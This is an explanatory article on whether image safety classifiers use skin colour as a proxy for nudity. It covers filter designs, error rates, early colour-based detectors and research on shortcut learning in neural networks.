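# Do image safety classifiers use skin colour as a proxy for nudity?

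## What nudity filters measure and what counts as a proxy

A nudity filter is software that blocks, blurs or discards pictures of naked people. Social networks run these filters on users' uploads, and the makers of image generators run them on their models' output. Each filter contains an NSFW classifier, a model that scores how likely an image is to be "not safe for work", usually because of nudity or sexual content. The filter acts on images that score above a set threshold.

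The earliest nudity detectors counted skin-coloured pixels. Later detectors are neural networks that learn from examples, without a hand-written colour rule. Critics suspect that many of these networks have learned something close to the old rule anyway. Whether they are right depends partly on what they mean by "skin colour", which can refer to at least three different properties of a picture.

### Where filters sit

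Before a generator exists, developers can run a classifier over the images they have collected for training and remove those that score too high. Akyon and Temizel (2023), in *State-of-the-Art in Nudity Classification*, describe this as the job of the safety checker from LAION, an organisation that publishes very large collections of captioned web images. Once the generator is in use, a text filter can block prompts, and image classifiers can check both the pictures that users upload for editing and the finished pictures. Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator from 2022, comes with a safety checker that replaces flagged finished pictures with a black image.

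Large commercial products combine these layers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), the company uses classifiers to reduce explicit material in the training data and a language model to refuse requests that break its rules. A separate monitoring model checks the text and images going into the generator, and the output before the user sees it. OpenAI tested the full system with prompts it wrote to provoke forbidden images. With one of the two new models, the system blocked 89.1% of attempts using sexual prompts, while 10.4% produced a harmless picture and 0.52% produced a forbidden one that would have reached the user.

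These figures do not show which layer blocked the images. They also don't measure how many harmless pictures were blocked, because every prompt was meant to produce something forbidden. A user whose request for a beach scene fails can't tell which layer refused it either, since the cause may be the word "bikini" in the prompt rather than anything in the image. Evidence about skin colour therefore has to come mainly from image classifiers that researchers can test separately from the rest of the system.

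### How the main designs work

A convolutional neural network works directly from the pixels. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested one built on InceptionV3, a standard network, for false alarms. The classifier shrinks each image to 299 by 299 pixels and passes it through a long series of layers. Each layer slides small grids of numbers across the output of the layer before it and records how strongly they match at each position. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger arrangements such as a limb or a face. The classifier outputs five scores between 0 and 1, for "porn", "hentai" (sexual drawings in a Japanese style), "sexy", "drawings" and "neutral". Leu and colleagues counted an image as NSFW if its "porn" score was above 0.7.

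To train such a network, developers run labelled images through it and repeatedly adjust its parameters until its scores come close to the labels. The procedure doesn't specify which features the network should use. Any feature that helps predict the label lowers the training error, whether it is a nipple, a bed or a large patch of beige.

The labels determine what the score means, and they vary between datasets. Akyon and Temizel point out that the "sexy" label in one research dataset, LSPD, includes explicit nudity along with bikinis, lingerie and cleavage, while the same label in the NudeNet dataset excludes explicit nudity. They ran LAION's checker on both without retraining it. Its F1 score for "sexy", a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both false alarms and misses, was 0.62 on LSPD and 0.86 on NudeNet. Some of that gap may reflect harder pictures, but some of it probably comes from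 the different definitions of "sexy".

Other designs start from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP turns an image or a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar content close together. A second LAION classifier keeps CLIP unchanged and adds a small three-layer network, trained on about 242,000 labelled images, that turns the embedding into a single score from 0 to 1. The small network takes little compute to train, but it can only use information already in the embedding. Captions mention clothes, beaches, women and colours, so the embedding probably contains a good deal of information that merely correlates with nudity.

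The Stable Diffusion safety checker also uses CLIP but needs no NSFW training of its own. The code published by Hugging Face (2023), a company that hosts open models, contains 17 stored embeddings, each standing for an unwanted concept. For an image embedding x and a concept embedding c, it computes the cosine similarity

cos(x, c) = (x · c) / (|x| |c|),

which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they have no direction in common. (The function in the code bears the name "cosine distance", but higher values mean closer.) Each concept k has its own threshold t, and the checker flags the image if, for any one of the 17,

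cos(x, c_k) − t_k + a > 0.

The term a is normally zero. It rises to 0.01 if the image exceeds the threshold for any of three further embeddings, which the code labels "special care". Such a match doesn't block an image by itself, but it makes the whole filter slightly stricter. For example, an image with a similarity of 0.195 to a concept whose threshold is 0.200 normally gets a result of −0.005 and is allowed. A special-care match raises the result to +0.005, and the filter blacks out the image.

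Vicki Boykis (2022) noted that the strictness setting in the same code depends on human judgement, and that the code gives the 17 concepts only as embeddings, without the words behind them. Readers can therefore follow the arithmetic but can't tell from the code which concepts an image is compared with.

Body-part detectors instead locate specific body parts in an image. NudeNet, which is the name of a detector as well as the dataset above, draws a box around each body part it finds and gives the box a label and a confidence score. The labels distinguish, for instance, an exposed breast from a covered one, and the operator chooses which to block. Because this kind of detector marks a location, a user can check whether the box contains a breast or a sand dune, but colour can still influence the label.

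The newest filters use a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and can apply a policy written in words. One example is the monitor in ChatGPT's image tool, which OpenAI describes as a multimodal model trained to reason about content policies and the intent of a prompt. In an older and cruder method, a captioning model describes the picture and the filter searches the caption for forbidden words. *A Framework for Portrait Stylization with Skin-Tone Awareness and Nudity Identification* (Kim, Kim and Nam, 2024) uses this method in a service that turns users' photographs into cartoon portraits, with a list of more than 100 words such as "naked". People can read the rule in both cases, but they can't see what the model takes from the pixels before the rule is applied, so colour may still affect the result even if the written policy never mentions it.

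### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most of these designs produce a score, a number that rises with the model's estimate of how closely the image matches the forbidden category. The score is not necessarily the probability that the image shows nudity. Among images that score 0.7, the share that show nudity could be 30% or 95%, depending on the classifier and the images people submit. The filter acts when the score exceeds a set value, the threshold. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a model that returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category, so developers can set their own threshold instead of using the built-in flag.

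A filter can go wrong in two ways. The false positive rate is the share of harmless images that it flags. The false negative rate is the share of nude images that it lets through. Each has its own denominator, which is easy to forget. Take 1,000 invented images, 950 of them harmless and 50 nude, and one classifier with two thresholds:

| Threshold | Harmless images flagged | False positive rate | Nude images missed | False negative rate |
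|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 19 of 950 | 2% | 5 of 50 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 57 of 950 | 6% | 1 of 50 | 2% |

Lowering the same classifier's threshold catches four more nudes but also flags 38 more harmless pictures. At the lower threshold, more than half of the flags are wrong (57 wrong, 49 correct), even though the false positive rate is only 6%, because harmless pictures are much more common than nudes.

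According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. At that volume, a filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% would block about 4 million harmless images a week.

Kim and colleagues compared filters on 12,252 photographs of people that human labellers had sorted into nude and normal. The Stable Diffusion checker missed 24.2% of the nudes, and LAION's small CLIP classifier missed 1.4%. The paper does not state the false positive rates, but its figures for accuracy and precision (the share of flagged images that were nude) imply that the checker flagged roughly a quarter of the normal photographs and LAION's classifier about 3%. A difference in strictness could not produce this result, because a stricter filter makes fewer errors of one kind and more of the other, whereas the checker made more of both. Caption matching was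 lenient. Nearly everything it flagged was nude, but it missed 42% of the nudes.

Researchers measure false negatives (nudity the filter misses) less often than false positives (harmless pictures it flags), for practical reasons. Leu and colleagues left out false negatives because they lacked well-labelled collections of NSFW images and because downloading and keeping such images raises ethical problems.

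### Three meanings of skin colour

Skin hue is the range of colours that human skin takes in photographs. Sand, wood and some foods fall in the same range, so a picture can be full of skin-hued pixels without containing a person.

Exposed skin is the share of a visible person that is bare body skin. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, needed a number for it when they studied whether the scoring models that steer image generators also sexualise the people in the pictures. They used software that divides a person into regions and defined the skin exposure ratio as

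body skin / (body skin + face + clothes + hair),

with each term an area in pixels. Say a figure covers 10,000 pixels, of which 2,000 are bare arms and legs, 500 face, 6,500 clothes and 1,000 hair. The ratio is 0.20. Put the same figure in swimwear, with 7,000 pixels of body skin and 1,500 of clothes, and it rises to 0.70. The face counts in the total but not on the top line, because otherwise a close-up portrait of a fully dressed person would come out as highly exposed.

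The ratio excludes the background, so a beach does not raise it. By definition, it does not depend on skin colour either. In practice, the software that outlines the regions could make more mistakes on some skin colours than on others, and colour would then affect the ratio. The ratio also does not account for which parts of the body are bare, so a man in shorts can easily score higher than a woman wearing only a long skirt.

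Skin tone is how light or dark a person's skin is. In audits, annotators usually judge it from the picture, and the datasets that Leu and colleagues used sort people into just two groups, lighter and darker. Skin tone is separate from the amount of exposed skin, since someone in a winter coat has a skin tone but shows almost no skin. Exposed skin can also have very little skin hue, as when a naked body is under blue stage lighting.

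People often switch between these meanings when they make claims about nudity filters. "The filter reacts to skin" could mean that it flags images of sand, that it flags images of swimmers, or that it treats light-skinned and dark-skinned people differently, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

### When a cue is a proxy

A proxy cue, or shortcut, is a feature that tends to appear with nudity in the training images but is not itself nudity. If most of the nude pictures in a training set show a bed and most of the harmless ones do not, a network can lower its error by responding to beds. It will then do well on test pictures from the same source but badly on pictures from a furniture catalogue.

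It is harder to decide whether exposed skin is a proxy, because that depends on what the filter is supposed to detect. Hive, a company that sells content classifiers, defines its categories in its *Visual Moderation* documentation. An image is NSFW if genitals, buttocks or female nipples are visible, even if they are covered by sheer clothing. Shirtless men and people in swimwear count only as "suggestive", however much skin they show, and unclothed toddlers count as neither. By these definitions, the amount of skin is not the criterion. But Hive also classes full nudity as NSFW when the genitals and nipples are out of sight, as in a side view. In those images, there is little for the classifier to detect except the absence of clothes.

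Exposed skin is partly legitimate evidence of nudity, because undressing exposes skin. Relying on it becomes a problem when the amount of skin affects the score more than which body parts are visible, so that a swimmer scores like a nude person. How serious the problem is depends on the platform's policy. A filter that mostly measures bare skin may suit a platform that bans underwear photographs. Standards also vary by culture. Kim and colleagues found that LAION's classifier confused bikini pictures with nudity, but added that some cultures do regard them as explicit. Abdel Magid and colleagues likewise call the concept of NSFW ambiguous and dependent on culture.

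Hue has a weaker claim. It is informative only because it can indicate that skin is present, and it indicates this badly, given how many other things share the colour. Once it is clear which parts of a body are bare, the colour of those parts adds nothing:

P(nude | bare parts, hue) = P(nude | bare parts).

A photograph of a naked person still shows a naked person when it is converted to black and white. Changing the person's skin tone should make no difference either, since how dark someone's skin is has no bearing on whether they are dressed.

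Light skin can predict the nudity label in a particular training set because of how the images were collected. This can happen if the nudes came mostly from pornography sites with light-skinned performers, while the harmless pictures came from a more varied source. A network trained on that set can learn the association from this sampling error and then apply it to the images it filters.

Reliance on a proxy is also a matter of degree. Few people would expect a modern network to use hue alone or to ignore colour entirely. The question is how much the score changes when the hue changes and the nudity stays the same, and whether that change is large enough to cross the threshold.

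### What reliance on hue predicts

If a classifier relies heavily on skin hue, harmless skin-coloured objects such as dunes, planks, bread and beige sofas should raise its score. Leu and colleagues found sausages, bananas and doughnuts among the pictures that the Stable Diffusion checker wrongly flagged. Sausages are close to skin colour, but bananas are yellow, and in the doughnut pictures the heat map, which shows the regions that most raised the score, centred on the hole. Leu and colleagues suspect that some of the checker's 17 hidden concepts correspond to similar shapes. The other two classifiers they tested flagged none of the pictures that showed only food. Shape seems a better explanation than hue for these errors, and a fair test of hue would need objects that match skin in colour but don't resemble any part of the body.

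A filter that relies on skin colour should also miss nudity in other colours, such as greyscale photographs, body paint, strong coloured lighting and cartoon characters with green skin. But a filter can miss these for other reasons. If its training set held few greyscale pictures, it may do worse on all greyscale images, including those of dressed people, which would be a general weakness with unfamiliar images. Coloured lighting flattens shadows and texture as well as shifting the hue. Hive's class for realistic nudity deliberately excludes classical paintings and sculptures, so a low score for a marble nude is correct under its policy. Annotators who think of black-and-white nudes as art could introduce a similar, unwritten exemption into a training set.

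If a classifier uses skin colour as a proxy for nudity and learned its range of skin colours mostly from light-skinned nudes, it should raise more false alarms for light-skinned people and miss more nudity among dark-skinned people. A gap in false alarms alone is weak evidence of such a proxy, because photographs of the two groups may also differ in clothing, pose, setting or the share of women, any of which could affect the score. Small samples add noise; in the two photo collections that Leu and colleagues used, images of lighter-skinned people outnumbered the others by about eight to one. Equal error rates would not rule out a proxy either. Light and dark skin differ more in brightness than in hue, so a classifier could rely heavily on hue, and wrongly flag sandy beaches as a result, yet have similar error rates for both groups.

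## Early detectors that used skin colour as their rule

The programmers of the first nudity detectors chose by hand which colours counted as skin and wrote them into the code, so it is clear without studying any errors that the detectors relied on skin hue. Their errors are still useful because they show how a filter that uses hue fails, and trained networks can be compared with it.

### The 1996 detector

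*Finding Naked People* (Fleck, Forsyth and Bregler, 1996) described a program that searched for nudes in two stages. A skin filter looked for large areas with the colour and texture of skin. A "grouper" then checked whether those areas contained possible limbs that could fit together as a body.

The colour rule was based on how blood makes skin red and the pigment melanin makes it yellow or brown, so that skin hues lie between red and yellow. Skin colours are also moderately saturated, meaning stronger than grey but weaker than a pure colour. More melanin makes skin both yellower and more saturated, so Fleck and colleagues shifted the range of accepted hues towards yellow as saturation rose. Using one fixed range for all saturations made the filter accept many more things that were not skin.

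A digital picture stores a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, usually from 0 to 255. The program took the logarithm of each value and worked with the differences. Forsyth and Fleck (1999), in *Automatic Detection of Human Nudes*, the later journal article about the system, gave the formulas:

L(x) = 105 log₁₀(x + 1 + n)

Rg = L(R) − L(G)

By = L(B) − (L(G) + L(R)) / 2

The term n is a random number between 0 and 1 that prevents bands of false colour in dark areas. Rg rises as a pixel becomes redder, and By falls as it becomes yellower. When By is plotted on the horizontal axis and Rg on the vertical axis, the point's angle gives the hue and its distance from the origin, √(Rg² + By²), gives the saturation.

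Dimming the light on a surface reduces its red, green and blue values by about the same factor, which hardly changes the differences between their logarithms. For example, leaving out the random term, an invented skin pixel with red 200, green 140 and blue 110 has an Rg of about 16 and a By of about −19, which gives a hue of 140 degrees and a saturation of 25. At 40% of the brightness, the pixel's colour values fall to 80, 56 and 44, but its hue and saturation stay almost the same.

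*Naked People Skin Filter*, by Fleck and Forsyth, gives the exact limits so that others could rebuild the filter. A pixel has the right colour if its hue is between 110 and 150 and its saturation between 20 and 60, or its hue is between 130 and 170 and its saturation between 30 and 130. Both of the invented pixels pass. A grey pixel fails because its saturation is zero, so the filter can't find skin in a black-and-white photograph.

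The pixel must also lie in a smooth area, because skin has little texture unless it is very hairy. To measure texture, the program blurs the brightness of the image, subtracts the blurred version from the original and smooths the size of the differences. It rules out any pixel with a value above 5.

Shiny patches of skin can look almost white and fail the colour test, which leaves holes in the marked areas. The program fills these holes by marking any pixel if at least an eighth of the pixels within a radius of about 24 pixels passed the test. The images are roughly 128 by 192 pixels. If the marked areas then cover at least 30% of the image, the program passes the image to the grouper.

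That 30% is a share of the whole picture, but the skin exposure ratio that Abdel Magid and colleagues used is a share of the visible person. A close-up portrait of a fully dressed person can therefore pass the skin filter, while a picture of a naked person in the distance can fail it.

The grouper works only on the marked areas. It looks for pairs of nearly parallel edges, which could be the two sides of an arm or a leg, and treats straight strips of even width as possible body segments. Two segments of similar width that meet end to end can form a limb. Two limbs, or a limb and a single segment, can form a "girdle", such as a pair of hips, if a line of plausible length can join them. Two thighs can also join a trunk about twice as wide as either thigh. The grouper rejects arrangements that a skeleton can't form, and it reports a nude if at least one girdle or thigh-and-trunk group remains.

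### How much of the work colour did

Fleck and colleagues tested the program on 138 pictures of naked people and 1,401 control images without any. It found 72 of the nudes and wrongly flagged 48 of the controls, giving it 52% recall and 60% precision. As the paper went to press, an improved grouper reached 74% precision and 44% recall on a larger set.

The 1999 article reports a test on 565 nudes and 4,289 controls, which had already appeared in a short conference paper by Forsyth and Fleck, in *Identifying nude pictures*. It also describes two extra checks on each strip: most of its interior has to be skin-coloured, and the pattern of light and shade across it has to stay similar along its length. Both tests give separate figures for the skin filter:

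| Test | Detector | Nudes marked | Controls marked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | Skin filter alone | 119 of 138 (86%) | 104 of 1,401 (7.4%) | 53% |
| First test | Skin filter and grouper | 72 of 138 (52%) | 48 of 1,401 (3.4%) | 60% |
| Larger test | Skin filter alone | 448 of 565 (79%) | 485 of 4,289 (11.3%) | 48% |
| Larger test | Skin filter and grouper | 241 of 565 (43%) | 182 of 4,289 (4.2%) | 57% |

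In both tests, the grouper removed more than half of the false alarms, but it also rejected about four in ten of the nudes that the skin filter had found. Many of these nudes were close-ups without arms or legs, or side views with the arms hanging down.

Precision depends on how many nudes a collection contains, so Forsyth and Fleck also calculated a "response ratio", the percentage of nudes marked divided by the percentage of controls marked. A detector that guesses at random scores 1. The skin filter scored 7.0 in the larger test. The grouper, judged only on the images the skin filter passed to it, scored 1.4. Most of the system's ability to separate nudes from other pictures therefore came from the skin filter, which measured colour, texture and area.

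Forsyth and Fleck still thought the skin filter was useless on its own because it raised too many false alarms. Some were portraits, and others were pictures of wood, rock, animal fur, certain foods and desert sand, which later police software also flagged.

The choice of control images matters a good deal. In the first test, 1,241 of the 1,401 control images came from the California Department of Water Resources and showed landscapes, animals and industrial sites. The larger test added 2,901 images from a commercial photo library sorted by subject. Even with the grouper running, the system flagged 12 of the 20 sampled pictures from a disc called "Desserts" and 8 of 20 from one called "Caverns", but only 3 of 20 from "Beautiful women".

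Twenty pictures per disc is a small sample, and the grouper also misidentified edges in the desserts as limbs. But those pictures reached the grouper because large parts of them were skin-coloured and their texture was too coarse for the filter to detect. Of 58 control photographs of faces and clothed people, 50 failed the skin filter, mostly because the faces took up too little of the picture. A detector that relies on hue and area will therefore ignore most clothed people but flag desserts such as crème caramel.

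### Learning the colours from examples

Fleck and her colleagues had set their colour limits by hand. In *Statistical Color Models with Application to Skin Detection*, Jones and Rehg, who worked at the computer maker Compaq, replaced the limits with counts of pixel colours in photographs. They took 13,640 photographs from the web and outlined the skin in the 4,675 that showed any, which gave them about 80 million skin pixels. The photographs without skin supplied 855 million pixels for comparison.

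They then divided the possible colours into bins. Their best version split red, green and blue into 32 levels each, which makes 32,768 bins. For each bin they counted how many skin pixels and how many non-skin pixels fell into it, and divided each count by the total for its class. A pixel counts as skin if

P(colour | skin) / P(colour | non-skin) ≥ θ,

where θ is a threshold that the user sets. The top of the fraction is the share of all skin pixels that have this colour, and the bottom is the same share for non-skin pixels.

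Suppose a collection has 1 million skin pixels and 9 million others (all the numbers in this example are invented). One bin, a light brown, contains 300 of the skin pixels and 540 of the others. These are shares of 0.0003 and 0.00006, so the ratio is 5, meaning the colour is five times as common in skin as elsewhere. But only 300 of the 840 pixels in the bin are skin, because the collection has nine times as many non-skin pixels as skin pixels.

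The threshold can correct for this:

θ = (cost of a false alarm × P(non-skin)) / (cost of a miss × P(skin)).

If both mistakes are equally bad, θ is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and the light brown pixel does not count as skin. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, θ drops to 3 and the same pixel counts as skin.

In the photographs, 97% of the exact colours that occurred in skin pixels also occurred in non-skin pixels. The method still works because it compares how often each colour occurs in the two groups. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, it classified 88% of skin pixels and 88% of non-skin pixels correctly. (Jones and Rehg call this an "equal error rate of 88%", although the error rate is 12%.) About one pixel in ten in their photographs was skin, so in 1,000 typical pixels this threshold would correctly mark about 88 as skin and wrongly mark about 108 others. Wood and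 copper-coloured metal were among the things most often mistaken for skin.

Jones and Rehg judged whole images by reducing each one to seven numbers. Four described the skin pixels: their share of the image, their average probability of being skin, the size of the largest connected patch and the number of patches. The fifth was the percentage of colours missing from both sets of counts. The last two were the image's height and width, because nudes are often framed to fit a standing or reclining figure. They trained a small neural network on 10,679 labelled images to turn these numbers into a score. The label "adult" meant visible genitals or female breasts.

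At one threshold, the detector caught 85.8% of adult images and flagged 7.5% of the others. Its most common false alarm was a close-up of a face. Jones and Rehg compared it with Forsyth and Fleck's system at matching false positive rates:

| False positive rate | Forsyth and Fleck | Jones and Rehg |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3% | 79.3% of nudes found (skin filter alone) | 88.0% |
| 4.2% | 42.7% of nudes found (with grouper) | 75.0% |

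Jones and Rehg concluded that colour deserved a bigger role than earlier systems had given it, which is nearly the opposite of Forsyth and Fleck's view that skin also has to come in the right shapes. The comparison can't settle the disagreement because the test images were different, as Jones and Rehg partly acknowledged. Their adult images came from a crawl that started at pornographic sites, and their harmless ones came from a separate crawl of other sites. They left out 6,082 harmless images that the first crawl had also found. Some of those were icons and other graphics, but photographs of lightly dressed models on the same sites would have been a much harder test than ordinary web pictures.

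Colour detection was also faster. Jones and Rehg's detector took 43 milliseconds per image, while Forsyth and Fleck's grouper processed about ten images an hour.

The labels in this experiment referred to genitals and breasts, but the network received only a summary of colours and patch sizes, plus the image's dimensions, so it could not identify those body parts. Hue served as a proxy for skin, and the amount of skin as a proxy for nudity. Close-ups of faces get flagged because they show a lot of real skin, so better skin detection would not remove that error.

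### What the designers reported about skin tone

Fleck and colleagues reported in the paper that most of the people in the 1996 test images were white. On their page about the skin filter, Fleck and Forsyth described the test set as heavily biased towards white women and said they had tuned the filter on other images so that it would work on other races.

The 1999 article goes further and says that the filter seems to work equally well on all races. The evidence is thin. It comes from the 58 photographs of faces and clothed people, which covered a wider range of skin tones than the nudes did. The filter marked a recognisable part of the face in only 30 of them, and the article gives no breakdown by group. The filter's design supports the claim better. It ignores brightness and allows for the stronger, yellower colour of skin with more melanin, so dark skin has a fair chance of passing, but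 it is unknown whether it passed as often as light skin.

Jones and Rehg published no results by skin tone either. Their method does depend on brightness, since dark brown and light brown fall into different bins. If few people in the training photographs had dark skin, dark browns would make up a small share of the skin pixels, and their ratio would be low.

A second version of their model hints at the balance of skin tones in the photographs. It summarises skin as 16 clusters of colour, and the darkest, centred on red 74, green 30 and blue 18, has about 3% of the weight. Light skin in shadow can also fall into that cluster, so the figure doesn't show how many dark-skinned people were in the photographs. Jones and Rehg noticed that the detector tended to miss skin in shadow.

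### The same rule in later tools

Skin detection remained standard for a long time. In *Skin Sheriff*, Platzer (2014) called it the basis of almost every pornography filter. *A Mid-level Video Representation based on Binary Descriptors* (2016) surveyed the literature and found that most work on detecting pornography relied on skin colour or shape, and that the shape methods it covered also began by looking for skin-coloured pixels.

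An investigator with a seized computer may have to search hundreds of thousands of pictures, so a crude skin colour filter that puts the most likely matches first saves police time even if it makes many mistakes. *A novel skin tone detection algorithm for contraband image analysis* (Choudhury, Rogers and colleagues, 2008) described such a filter for File Hound, a program that more than 100 law enforcement agencies used. In a test, the filter had an accuracy of 78.55%, with 20.64% errors of one type and 0.81% of the other. The three figures add up to 100%, so the error figures appear to be shares of all the test images rather than false positive and false negative rates.

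Magnet Forensics' *Filter by skin tone percentage* describes a similar function in AXIOM, a commercial forensic product. Investigators can filter pictures and videos by the percentage of skin colour they contain, from 0 to 100. In both products, "skin tone" means the colours that mark a pixel as skin, and neither product sorts people by how light or dark their skin is.

NuDetective is a free tool that two members of the Brazilian Federal Police developed in 2010 to find child abuse images at crime scenes. Eleuterio and Polastro explain in *An overview of NuDetective Forensic Tool and its usage* that it checks file names and compares files with lists of known material, but its image analysis relies on skin colour. The tool first identifies skin pixels using a fixed rule on red, green and blue values. It then applies its own version of the method in Ap-apid's *An algorithm for nudity detection*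 (2005), which classifies any image with no more than about 15% skin pixels as not nude and judges the rest by the sizes and positions of the skin regions. Ap-apid's original version detected 94.8% of 421 nude images and wrongly flagged 5.0% of 635 other images.

To save time, NuDetective shrinks large pictures to 0.01 megapixels, roughly 100 by 100 pixels, before analysing them. Eleuterio and Polastro found that this barely changed the results. At that size a nipple may be only a pixel or two wide, or gone, but the share of the picture that is skin-coloured stays about the same.

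In Eleuterio and Polastro's experiments, the tool had a recall of 95.4% and a precision of 93.0%. But when they surveyed 28 Brazilian users, half of those who answered a question about problems complained of many false positives. Both results can be true, because an ordinary hard disk probably holds far more holiday snaps and portraits than a test collection does. About three quarters of those who had used the tool in real cases had still found illegal files with it. Eleuterio and Polastro planned to add face detection to filter out portraits, which Jones and Rehg had also reported as a source of false positives.

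A method for websites and phone apps did add it. Emon (2020), in *A Novel Nudity Detection Algorithm for Web and Mobile Application Development*, combined a colour rule with Google's face detector. A pixel counts as skin if all of these hold:

- red is above 95, green above 40 and blue above 20;
- red is higher than green and blue, and differs from green by more than 15;
- hue is between 0 and 50 degrees, and saturation between 0.23 and 0.78 (on a different scale from the 1996 filter's).

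If the picture contains a face, the program divides the number of skin pixels in the face by the total number of skin pixels and reports nudity when the result is below 0.15. If there is no face, it reports nudity when skin pixels make up more than 38% of the image.

A close-up portrait now passes, because the face accounts for most of the skin. But anything else that is skin-coloured lowers the ratio. Suppose a woman in a coat stands on a beach, with 4,000 skin pixels in her face and 60,000 pixels of sand that satisfy the colour rule. The ratio is 4,000 / 64,000, or about 0.06, and the program reports a nude. A swimmer whose face makes up a tenth of her visible skin is also reported as a nude, even with no sand in the picture.

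The requirement that red exceed 95 also makes the result depend on brightness, which the 1996 filter deliberately left out. Of the two invented pixels above, the brighter one (200, 140, 110) counts as skin under Emon's rule. The darker one (80, 56, 44) has the same hue and saturation but doesn't count because its red value is too low. The rule is therefore more likely to miss dark skin and skin in shadow. Emon gave no results by skin tone, so the size of the effect is unknown.

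Emon tested the method on 435 nude and 345 other images. He reported its accuracy as 97% in one place and 95% in others, and as 99% when the skin detection works well. He did not report how many of the harmless images the program flagged. He noted that a colour rule fails on black-and-white pictures, which he considered rare in apps.

These programs are strong evidence that skin hue is a useful cue for nudity. It is also easy to compute, and a network could easily learn it in training. But the programs don't show whether later networks did, because people decided in advance that each program would use skin colour. Jones and Rehg's network could not have learned to recognise a breast from the seven numbers it received. A network that receives the whole picture can learn to recognise breasts, skin colour or some mixture of the two, and only experiments on such networks can show which.

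## Experiments on colour and texture in general image networks

Most experiments testing which features a trained network uses involve ordinary objects such as cats, cars and clocks. They help explain why a nudity classifier could learn to rely on skin hue, and they offer ways to test for it. They also show that a finding about one task can be wrong for another.

### Why training can favour a cheap cue

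Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 500 nude and 500 clothed photographs (the numbers are invented). Skin-coloured pixels are abundant in 450 of the nude pictures and 50 of the clothed ones. A rule that labels every such picture nude and the rest clothed would get 450 of each kind right, which is 90% accuracy, without using any information about body parts. It would score about 90% again on more pictures from the same source.

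The filter then classifies 500 photographs of swimmers and close-up portraits. None contain nudity, but 300 have many skin-coloured pixels, and the filter flags all 300. Its false positive rate is 60% on these photographs, up from 10% on the training pictures, although its rule is the same.

The skin-coloured pixels in those 300 pictures are real skin, so a network that measured exposed skin and ignored hue could make the same mistakes.

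In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trace many failures of neural networks to shortcuts like this one, such as recognising cows by the grass around them. In a toy experiment, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned their positions.

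The network could also have classified the training pictures correctly by shape, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing it on pictures from the same source can't reveal which rule it learned, so high accuracy on a standard nudity test set is weak evidence that a classifier recognises nudity.

Geirhos and colleagues also point out that once a simple rule predicts the labels, the usual measure of training error does little to make a network learn more. In the invented example, the colour rule still gets 100 pictures wrong, so training would continue to push the network towards other features. How far it moves towards them depends partly on how hard they are to learn.

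Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, compared how hard several cues are for networks to learn. They built training sets of simple shapes on a black background in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly, then tested the networks on pictures where the cues disagreed. All three types of network followed colour almost every time. To investigate why, the researchers looked for the smallest network that could learn each cue. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600, shape 17,600 and orientation more than 273,000.

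Scimeca and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs of faces, using age, gender and ethnicity as the competing cues. The networks relied most on ethnicity, which the researchers interpreted as a bias towards skin colour. This is plausible, but the data don't establish it, because ethnicity labels also correlate with hair and facial features. None of the three cues fully explained the networks' accuracy, so the networks were probably also using other cues.

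In real training sets, a cheap cue is usually less reliable than the feature it stands in for. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when a network will give it up. They treat training as a search for the rule p with the lowest total cost

L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training images, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per image needed to make up for the rule's poor predictions. The first cost is fixed, while the second grows with every image.

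Suppose the colour rule takes 50 bits to describe. It is right 90% of the time, so correcting its mistakes takes about 0.47 bits per image. A rule that recognises exposed body parts might take 5,000 bits to describe and make no mistakes. With 1,000 training images, the colour rule takes about 520 bits in total, far fewer than the body-part rule. With 20,000 images, it takes about 9,400. The body-part rule takes fewer bits once there are more than roughly 10,600 images.

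Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured handwritten digits, which networks had to sort into those below 5 and the rest. In one version, the digit's shape always indicated the right answer, and its colour was right 75% of the time. Networks relied on colour when they had few training pictures and on shape when they had more. When colour was less reliable, the switch to shape took fewer pictures. Across all the settings they tried, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

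More data did not always help. In another version, the shape indicated the correct answer only 85% of the time, and a pattern along the edge of the picture showed how to interpret the colour. With enough examples, the networks switched from using the shape to using that pattern. A large nudity dataset could similarly teach a network to recognise the websites its pictures came from. But the experiment used very simple networks and tiny pictures, so it can't show how many photographs a nudity classifier would need.

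### Shape against texture

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested the then-common assumption that convolutional networks recognise objects by their shape, as people mostly do. The study used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to combine the shape of one object with the texture of a different one. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, classified a cat with the skin of an elephant as an Indian elephant.

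The researchers made 1,280 of these "cue-conflict" pictures from 16 categories and showed them to people and to four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 categories. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

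Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how the patches fitted together. The correct ImageNet category was among its top five answers for 70% of the pictures. A patch that size can show a smooth, beige surface, but usually not that the surface is part of a breast.

Colour seemed to matter little. People and networks recognised greyscale versions of the objects about as well as the originals. The test was easy, though, because the researchers used only pictures that all four networks already classified correctly.

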